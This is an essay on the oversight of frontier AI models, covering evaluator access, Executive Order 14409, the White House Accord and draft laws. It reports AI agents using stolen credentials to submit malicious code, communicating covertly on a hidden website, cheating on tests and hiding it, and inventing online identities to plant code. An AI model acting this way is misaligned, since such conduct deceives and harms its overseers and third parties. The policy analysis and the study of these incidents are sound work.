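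Short of time, the investigators used OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 to go through the transcripts. A footnote quoted in readers' comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* describes a case in which a model had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking description. The AI reading the transcript didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh. The investigators caught this error, but with 1,300 transcripts and six days, they may have missed others.

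Evidence from outside the one-week window turned up soon afterwards. In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, apparently from OpenAI's agents, which had been using it to communicate for weeks. The researchers thought OpenAI had known by June. In the letter, included in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, he asked whether METR and Redwood had received any data about this and whether OpenAI had turned down any of their requests. OpenAI may have drawn a narrow boundary just to get some answers out quickly, and METR had said that narrower first investigations could be useful for that. But because of the boundary, the investigators couldn't say whether the hack was a one-off, which is probably what most people wanted to know.

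### What is missing from ordinary reviews

Reviews before a release also have gaps, and the most common complaint is too little time. For its first look at GPT-4.5, in February 2025, METR received an earlier version of the model a week before release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reports that two months later METR had what it called a relatively short time with OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. A rushed test can show that a model is able to do something, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is unable to.

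Evaluators face a similar problem when they test an early version of a model. According to the LessWrong post *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, AISI first tested an early form of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and later found that the final version was substantially more capable. Any upper limit on the model's abilities that AISI had inferred from the first tests would have been too low for the final version.

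Developers seem more willing than before to give evaluators versions of their models without safeguards. METR got what it called a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and CAISI often gets something similar. But when METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring. If that assurance had been wrong, METR's scores and its estimate of the risk would have been too low.

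That was one of a table of assurances. OpenAI also told METR that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, that it had shared any technique known to improve the model's performance drastically, and that it hadn't directly trained the model to disguise bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR said it had not verified any of this and was assuming it to be true. The claim about contrary evidence is hard to check because a developer may run hundreds of tests, and an evaluator who sees only some of them can't tell whether they are typical. METR's conclusion that the model was low-risk therefore depends partly on OpenAI having looked properly through its own files and answered honestly, though there's no sign that it didn't.

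A model's written reasoning is a different kind of record, and METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate how much a measurement can depend on knowing how the model got its answers. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a skilled person's work) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, for example by extracting a task's hidden answers. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. An evaluator who saw only the final answers could easily have reported the higher figure, which is more than 20 times the lower one. METR had the raw reasoning and still didn't consider any of its figures a robust measurement.

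Access to a model's reasoning also becomes less useful if the reasoning stops being a reliable guide to what the model is doing, because an evaluator could read all of it and still miss something important. Blumenthal noted in his letter that OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" when it launched the model in September.

Details of a company's internal safeguards are harder to get than model access, and a short review before release doesn't usually include them. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents, which mildly reassured METR that the company would probably notice something worse. But if the next model misbehaves much less, it might be better behaved or it might have learned to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. METR said an ordinary evaluation before release can't show which, because that requires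 deep access to the company's internal systems.

### How much voluntary access has achieved

Developers have a good answer to part of this complaint, because some of the access they have granted is very deep and evaluators have used it to find real faults. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR's summaries. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of its report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) published a review of it.

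The government institutes have also produced results. Developers publish a "system card" with each major model, describing its abilities and risks. Transformer found that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos both list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. Neither card lists any from CAISI. That developers keep inviting AISI back suggests they want more than an endorsement.

Asking the developer questions can help too, even when the evaluator has to take the answers on trust. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to a checklist made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. METR also sees some advantages in the informal arrangement. It called the GPT-5.6 evaluation "an excellent step forward"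 and was glad to try methods without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. This is reasonable, since nobody yet knows exactly what a law should require developers to hand over.

All this shows that developers do let evaluators see some things that matter, contrary to the crude version of the complaint. It also shows that companies can give outsiders sensitive material without disaster, which makes it harder for them to refuse the next request on grounds of secrecy alone.

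METR's three-week exercises do less to answer the complaint about incomplete data. The vulnerabilities METR found show that outsiders with good access can find things the company's own staff missed, but they also suggest that shorter, shallower reviews have been missing similar things. And a fault in a system the evaluator was allowed to attack is little evidence about the systems it wasn't allowed to attack. METR, for instance, tested only a subset of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems.

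Deep access also varies between companies. The most detailed published examples come from Anthropic and OpenAI, although Google and Meta also gave METR access to their internal models for its joint risk report. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, reported that civil society groups thought Google DeepMind was falling short of its voluntary commitments in how it released new models. No rule required any of these companies to share their models.

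An evaluator doesn't gain a right to access by doing good work, either. AISI had found several flaws in the Mythos and Fable models that Anthropic released in June, but three months later AISI had no power to demand access to Mythos 5.1.

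## The case for keeping review voluntary and its criteria confidential

The Trump administration doesn't want a law that would make reviewers publish their standards and developers hand over their data. Its officials argue that formal rules would slow American companies down and go out of date almost immediately, and that publishing some details of the tests would help attackers. Sam Altman has also opposed a licensing law. *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he urged Congress to fund the Commerce Department's testing but not to make developers get approval before a release.

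Some free-market groups dislike both licensing and secrecy. Security specialists also disagree among themselves. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that voluntary commitments are a start but that real safety will need enforceable standards and independent oversight.

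### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The administration's approach rests on Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Trump nearly signed an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks lobbied against it overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said he didn't want a "blocker" in the way of America's lead over China. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and the June order cut that to 30.

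Section 3 sets up the review. Clause (a) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's civilian cyber-security agency, to "develop and maintain" a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold concerns hacking only, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not be covered. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, takes "maintain" to mean that the benchmarks will change as models improve, and contrasts them with the EU's published criteria.

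The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its own results. The director of the National Security Agency must consult other officials before designating a model, but the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the director has authority over both the standard and the decision about whether a model meets it. The law firm Ropes & Gray added that the public can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard. The firm also thought foreign developers might hesitate to give unreleased models to an American intelligence agency.

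Clause (b) lists three things a developer may choose to do. It may ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. This partly answers the complaint about predictability, since a developer that can't read the threshold can still find out whether a model meets it. The developer may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners", and it may work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days come before the first limited release, not before the public launch, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners-only stage lasts.

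Clause (c) bars officials from reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. This protects developers less than it seems to, because section 5 preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Fable 5. Section 5 also rules out any right that a developer could enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue under the order if a review ran to 40 days.

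### The reasons for this approach

Officials talk most about speed and room to adapt. At the Black Hat security conference in August, National Cyber Director Cairncross said that a regulatory regime would "strangle" innovation and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026) reports that he wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which industry and government share information. In June, Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment whichever agency ran the tests, according to the Hindustan Times.

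Technical standards for AI can go out of date quickly, though 48 hours is an exaggeration. Several laws and bills identify powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, such as 10²⁶ operations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that such thresholds become outdated because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing, and can add new abilities after the main training without crossing the threshold. A benchmark of what a model can do avoids this problem, and officials can update it without waiting for Congress. But only the numbers and the tests go out of date this quickly. A rule about who decides, when the 30 days start or how a developer can appeal could probably last for several generations of models.

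The case for secrecy is strongest for the test items. If an exercise asks a model to exploit a flaw in software that power companies still use, publishing the exercise would tell attackers about the flaw. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) accepts that some secrecy may be unavoidable, because detailed benchmarks could show attackers how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Letting security agencies do the work also has an advantage. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can replicate. An evaluator who uses classified intelligence to design a test can hardly publish it.

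Secrecy about the threshold is harder to justify. De Mooy compares AI to encryption, which the government has long treated as having both military and civilian uses. For decades, the government published the key length at which export controls applied but kept its assessment methods classified. She thinks it could likewise publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger an AI review. An equivalent of key length would be hard to find because hacking ability isn't a single number, and developers might game a published threshold. Still, they would learn more from even a rough description than from "Mythos level".

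The remaining argument is that companies cooperate more willingly when nobody is forcing them. Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 review is some evidence for this. In Mint's *Sam Altman reveals OpenAI modified ChatGPT-5.6 after US government testing*, he described officials reporting a problem and OpenAI either fixing it or arguing that the behaviour was good. A company facing a fine might have sent lawyers instead of engineers. Altman also expected the next review to go more smoothly, as both sides learned from the first.

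The next review covered Astra, the first model that OpenAI rated as having a "critical" level of hacking ability. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that Altman called this review productive too. He said the process wasn't mandatory, and added, "But we of course did it." Later in September, OpenAI dropped the release of a newer Astra model over safety concerns. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope.

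So developers sometimes take part in reviews, change their models and hold them back without a law requiring it. Even Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting, describes most labs as responsible and cooperative. Altman's praise is weaker evidence that the reviews were any good, because OpenAI needs the administration's goodwill and outsiders can't compare his account with the government's findings, which officials haven't published.

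### The framework nobody outside can read

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework in clause (b). According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said on 3 August that they had met the deadline but wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Many people had expected to read the framework because the order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework itself. The official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

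The next day the administration briefed a group of companies. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. A source in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) said only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Both accounts may be right if there was more than one session that day.

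Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from Nolan's reporting and her summary of other outlets. It reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer doesn't let others download them), state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, but her source said officials hadn't clearly defined the last two terms. Companies should submit models that are nearly ready to launch. During the review, the models are kept in high-security environments that log all access, and the developer's employees have only limited use of them. If that last report is right, the framework addresses the danger from a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which many proposals miss.

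The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. That exempts the Chinese models that most worry the US government, although their developers probably wouldn't volunteer for an American review anyway.

The refusal to publish annoyed people on both the left and the right. Five Democratic senators had already written to the administration on 3 August to ask for a public framework and an appeals process, Campus Technology reported. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, signed a letter to Trump organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They accepted that there might be good reasons to withhold "some portions", but argued that the government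 must publish the standards, requirements and structure of the review (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, filed a freedom-of-information request in August for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies, and sued on 1 September, according to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. It narrowed the request two weeks later. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

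The refusal came on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of what it had found, which ran to 60 pages:

| Record | Length | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security, a cyber-security information law, internal deliberation |
| A draft executive order, dated 24 May, which the government cited for its legal authority | 7 pages | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
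| 28 emails and letters telling AI labs which partners it had cleared | 46 pages | National security, the same cyber-security law, confidential business information |

The government's lawyers have a fair point about the emails, because a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would interest both attackers and OpenAI's competitors. Their case for withholding the whole framework looks weaker. The national-security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet an official's defence in August of the decision not to publish didn't rely on classification. The seven pages may contain the threshold or something else that is secret. But the government also said it couldn't release any part of the document separately, even though a definition of "state-of-the-art" or a rule for starting the 30-day clock seems harmless. A judge could read the pages privately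 and decide. Bot Mutiny's report of 6 November mentions no ruling.

The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners about five weeks before they had finished the framework.

### Do secret criteria favour the firms already briefed?

The companies that saw the framework early also had a chance to shape it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments on a draft, according to a Politico report cited by Campus Technology. They asked to keep running A/B tests, which compare versions of a model, without government interference, and the White House agreed. The concession is modest and may be sensible, but companies that hadn't seen the draft had no chance to ask for changes.

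Smaller developers worry that they won't know whether to take part and that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed. Semafor pointed out on the morning of the briefing that a company nobody had briefed could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Open-weight companies told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model even if they wanted to. The coalition warns in its letter that a framework shared only with the largest companies could let them capture the regulator and entrench their own models.

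Most small developers have nothing to submit, because the framework reportedly covers only the best closed models. Leaving them out spares them the cost of a review and may help companies trying to catch up. The group at a real disadvantage is probably small: closed developers near the frontier that weren't at the briefing, and open-weight developers whose customers want some sign of official approval.

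The administration could give the same confidential briefing to any developer that asked, without publishing anything. That would help developers but not Congress or the public, who also have reasons to want to know the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that an outside review is meant to give people grounds for trusting a model. If nobody can see who did the testing or what counted as a pass, people have to take the government's word for the result as well as the company's.

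### Are the requests really voluntary?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". The left-leaning think tank accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and that the action against Anthropic may even have been legitimate. But officials now influence the standard a model must meet, who gets early access and when everyone else can use it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. In Nolan's article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, similarly called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

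Third Way has the opposite worry, that labs can walk away from a voluntary review at any time.

Which of these is right depends on how much a company has to lose. Campus Technology lists the government's means of pressure, including contracts, research funding and export controls. A company that sells to federal agencies and has watched a rival lose its best product for 19 days would find it very hard to refuse, while a company with no federal business, or one based abroad, could refuse more easily. The pressure may also change with the administration's priorities, so it is a poor substitute for a rule.

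This is a problem for the argument about willing cooperation. When Altman said OpenAI "of course" took part, he may have meant that any responsible company would, or that no sensible company would refuse this administration. An outsider would see the same behaviour in both cases. If fear of export controls explains much of the cooperation, voluntary review has lost one of its main advantages over a legal duty, and developers still lack the deadlines, written reasons and appeals that usually come with one.

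Altman seems to have misjudged the arrangement. On the day Trump signed the order, he wrote that it "gets the balance right", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. Three weeks later, officials were approving his customers one by one. He had endorsed the order before anyone had written the details, and flexible rules let officials add details that a company doesn't like.

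### The White House Accord

By September the public had learned of several cases in which companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems. The administration responded by relying even more on companies' goodwill. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord creates no legal requirements, although the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its measures into law as the technology develops.

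The accord differs from the June framework in who does the checking. Under the framework, government agencies test a model's hacking ability. Under the accord, each company sets up four layers of control over its own models, including an auditor from outside. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed dates for each layer, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

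| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | To assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
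| Independent board committee | To receive the reports and make sure that problems get fixed | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

This approach has some advantages over a government review. It covers training and internal use as well as release, and biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. Companies can also start straight away. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation, although he thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

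The accord doesn't settle what the auditors should test or how. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, which could expose them to antitrust claims because they are competitors setting rules together. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that plaintiffs have already sued over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development.

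The auditors have no stated right to information. The accord, as worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to work with an auditor who will "carry out independent assessments". None of the four layers entitles the auditor to particular models, records or interviews, or sets a penalty for a company that withholds them. The layers also don't require the auditor to report its findings to the government or the public.

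An auditor could still negotiate such rights in its contract, and a company that wanted a credible audit would have good reason to grant them. But the company chooses the auditor, so it can pick one that asks for less. Companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree on what it can see before it knows what it will be checking.

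## The case for a statute that binds reviewers and developers

An auditor working under the White House Accord will see only what its contract allows, and a developer that submits a model under Executive Order 14409 can't enforce the 30-day limit. Some people want one law to fix both problems. The law would let reviewers demand documents, answers and access to models. In return, reviewers would have to publish the standard they apply, meet deadlines, give written reasons for their decisions and let developers appeal.

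A statute that bound only reviewers or only developers would address just one of the two complaints. Binding both also has practical advantages. Developers will probably accept a compulsory review more readily if they get predictable procedures in return. And American courts are more willing to uphold a demand for information if the company can challenge it before paying a penalty.

### Why different people want it

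On the night of the June order, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Companies rarely ask for such a law, but Anthropic had just learned that the government could block its products without one, so a statute would mostly add protections. Anthropic also argued that if officials recalled every model with one narrow jailbreak, nobody could release a new one. A stated standard may therefore be the part of a statute most valuable to Anthropic.

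The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, worries more that a reviewer will find a danger and nobody will act on it. In July 2026 it proposed a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access to models for testing, set conditions for their release and intervene when harms come to light, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The institute thought AISI had world-class technical ability but depended on companies' cooperation and was cut off from regulators who could act. It had held much the same view since at least May 2024. Its *Safety first?* called for statutory powers and for testing AI with sector regulators in the settings where people use it.

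Supporters of a British law disagree about whether AISI should hold the powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. Keeping AISI separate from the regulator might preserve some of the openness that developers show to a reviewer who can't punish them. But developers who expect AISI to pass its results to the regulator may be as guarded with AISI as with the regulator.

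In America, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal want compulsory testing because they distrust AI companies. Senator Hawley's office complained in its announcement of their bill, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), that the risks of Big Tech's AI are growing "unchecked and underreported". The senators are worried about jobs and civil liberties as well as national security.

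The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft UK law from the campaign group ControlAI, would make developing superintelligence a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison. Deliberately giving the government false information could lead to two years in prison. Even this strict draft puts some duties on officials. Before prescribing precautions for developers, a minister would have to explain to Parliament how each one reduces the risk and why together they are no more restrictive than necessary.

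These groups would probably disagree over the first hard case under the law. If a regulator rejected a model on time and with clear reasons, Anthropic would have received the process it asked for, while ControlAI might ask why anyone had been allowed to train the model.

### The reporting duty of 2023

The US government has compelled AI developers to hand over safety information once before. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use" models or showed an intent to. These companies had to report their training plans, who held the model's weights, and how they protected both from theft. They also had to report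 the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a model to find its faults, and what they had done about those faults. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a much smaller model could be dangerous if it specialised in biology.

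A president can't create a duty like this without a law behind it. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industrial production and collect information about industries that matter for defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year. The Commerce Department sent its first demands in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, which would have required quarterly reports. Critics objected that Congress had passed the act to secure military supplies, not to oversee software. No court settled the question, because President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule.

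The duty covered the developer's own bad test results, which evaluators often lack. But it gave no outsider access to a model, set no standard for a model to meet and led to no decision about release. It also lasted less than 15 months. A president can easily remove a duty that rests on a predecessor's order, which is a good argument for putting the duty in a statute.

### Five texts compared

Two American states have since passed laws on frontier models, and members of Congress have written three competing texts.

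The weakest federal text is the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which would give CAISI a permanent legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee advanced it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The vote was unanimous, Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill authorises $20 million a year. Transformer found that some lawmakers had wanted more, but a House rule capped the amount.

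Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a far more ambitious draft earlier that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). As of July, nobody had formally introduced the draft. In Transformer's view, this clause left it almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, because most Democrats found the clause too broad.

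Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on 29 September 2025. The last action listed in LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee that day. As of December 2026, none of the three federal texts is law. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

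California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version, which is closer to California's law, in March 2026.

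| | Who may demand what | Penalty | Developer's procedural rights | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody; CAISI tests by voluntary agreement | None | A public definition of the systems covered; consultation before CAISI publishes standards | No publication of a developer's information without consent; no government may use it to regulate the developer |
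| Great American draft | Licensed auditors: records, staff and systems. CAISI: the auditors' full reports and evidence | Up to $1m per violation per day, through a court | Public rules, made after consultation; a chance to respond to findings; no appeal against an auditor's opinion | Developers may set narrow limits to protect secrets; audit reports exempt from freedom-of-information requests |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Secretary: code, training data, weights and details of training | At least $1m a day, and no deployment | A report on the test results; no pass standard, deadline or appeal | No clause |
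| SB 53 (California) | The state receives set reports; no new power to demand a model or files | Up to $1m per violation, through a court | The developer writes its own safety framework; no approval before release | Redactions allowed; incident and internal-risk reports exempt from public-records requests |
| RAISE Act (New York) | A state office receives disclosures and incident reports, and can write further rules | Up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones | Much as in California, plus the office's rules | Much as in California |

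None of the five fully combines predictable procedures with the power to demand information. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has the strongest powers but almost no procedure. Developers couldn't deploy a model unless they took part in the testing and handed over what the Energy Secretary needed, but they could legally release it even if it failed every test. The senators want to gather evidence, and the Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress. But the bill sets no time limit for the testing, so a Secretary who disliked a model could delay its launch by repeatedly asking for more material.

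The Great American draft comes closest to a statute that binds both reviewers and developers. Within a year, each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations would have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would report to CAISI every six months and could demand whatever it reasonably needed, including unredacted records and staff interviews. If the developer withheld anything, the auditor would have to say so in its report. The developer would then have 30 days to tell CAISI how it planned to address the findings, and would have to include the auditor's signed opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

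This would give the accord's auditors the right of access they now lack. It would also reveal some omissions, which might have been useful in the Hugging Face investigation. But the auditor would still work for the company that chose it, and Transformer notes that the company wouldn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

The draft states a standard, though not a very predictable one. The auditor must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest auditors could easily disagree, because nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe or how to weigh it against, say, faster drug discovery. The Commerce Secretary could write more precise thresholds and methods after public consultation, and developers would depend heavily on those rules. The scheme would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

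The draft also seems to contain a mistake that could undermine it. One clause bars any government from using information a developer gives CAISI to regulate that developer. Another tells CAISI to refer problems in the audits to the Attorney General for enforcement. A company facing a fine would cite the first clause in court. The ban, which is nearly identical to one in the AI Security and Innovation Act, probably comes from the tradition of voluntary testing. It makes sense there but doesn't fit a system of compulsory audits.

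California takes a different approach to predictability by having large developers write their own standards. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and can be fined for breaking it. The developer therefore knows the standard in advance, but it can also choose an easy one. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using its own models internally, but the act doesn't give the office the power to demand the full assessment. California's attorney general has general investigative powers that might help after a suspected violation.

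The state law also defines "serious incident" narrowly. Developers must report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, although they must also report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around their controls. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI could have argued that it didn't have to report the incident. The federal draft has no injury requirement and would probably have covered the break-in.

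New York could demand more of developers than California. Davis Polk (2026) describes similar duties in both states to publish risk documents and report incidents. But *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's Department of Financial Services will have a new office with power to write rules. Developers won't know how much the office will require until it writes the rules.

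The AI Security and Innovation Act has the best way of deciding which models to cover, even though it grants no powers. It would give CAISI 180 days to publish a definition based on what a system can do, and let CAISI update it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Great American draft and SB 53 all rely on the 10²⁶ threshold, and under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill changing it would take an act of Congress.

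### The British government's position

Labour promised a law for the developers of the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the government still hasn't introduced one. On 8 July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that he also defended the voluntary system, pointing out that AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. That defence looked weaker by the autumn, when AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1.

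AISI's tests have added to the pressure for a law. In late July it recorded 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and made up online identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The agents had internet access and some safeguards were off, so the tests don't show how the models behave for ordinary customers. But they raise the question of whether a law should require reviews to cover only the model or also the tools, passwords and internet access that an agent gets.

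Oli Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that people who think AISI already provides enough protection misunderstand its job, which is to understand dangers and advise on them. The Tony Blair Institute wants a narrow act that leaves thresholds, model access and reporting formats to a competent authority, so that they can change without a new act. That is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but developers couldn't judge how predictable the law was until the authority had written the details.

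### Searches and subpoenas

An American law would also have to survive a court challenge. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as people from unreasonable searches. The leading case on demands for business records is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), about a city rule under which hotel owners could be jailed for refusing to show police their guest registers on the spot. The Supreme Court struck the rule down, five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

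The Court has long allowed surprise inspections in a few closely regulated industries, but in *Patel* it counted only four: liquor, guns, mining and car scrapyards. AI developers could reasonably argue that their industry has too few rules to count as closely regulated.

Agencies have much more freedom if they send a written demand that the company can contest. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Court let the Federal Trade Commission require reports from salt producers. It required only that the agency have authority over the subject, that the demand be reasonably clear and that the information be relevant. The regular reports that California requires would probably meet this test easily.

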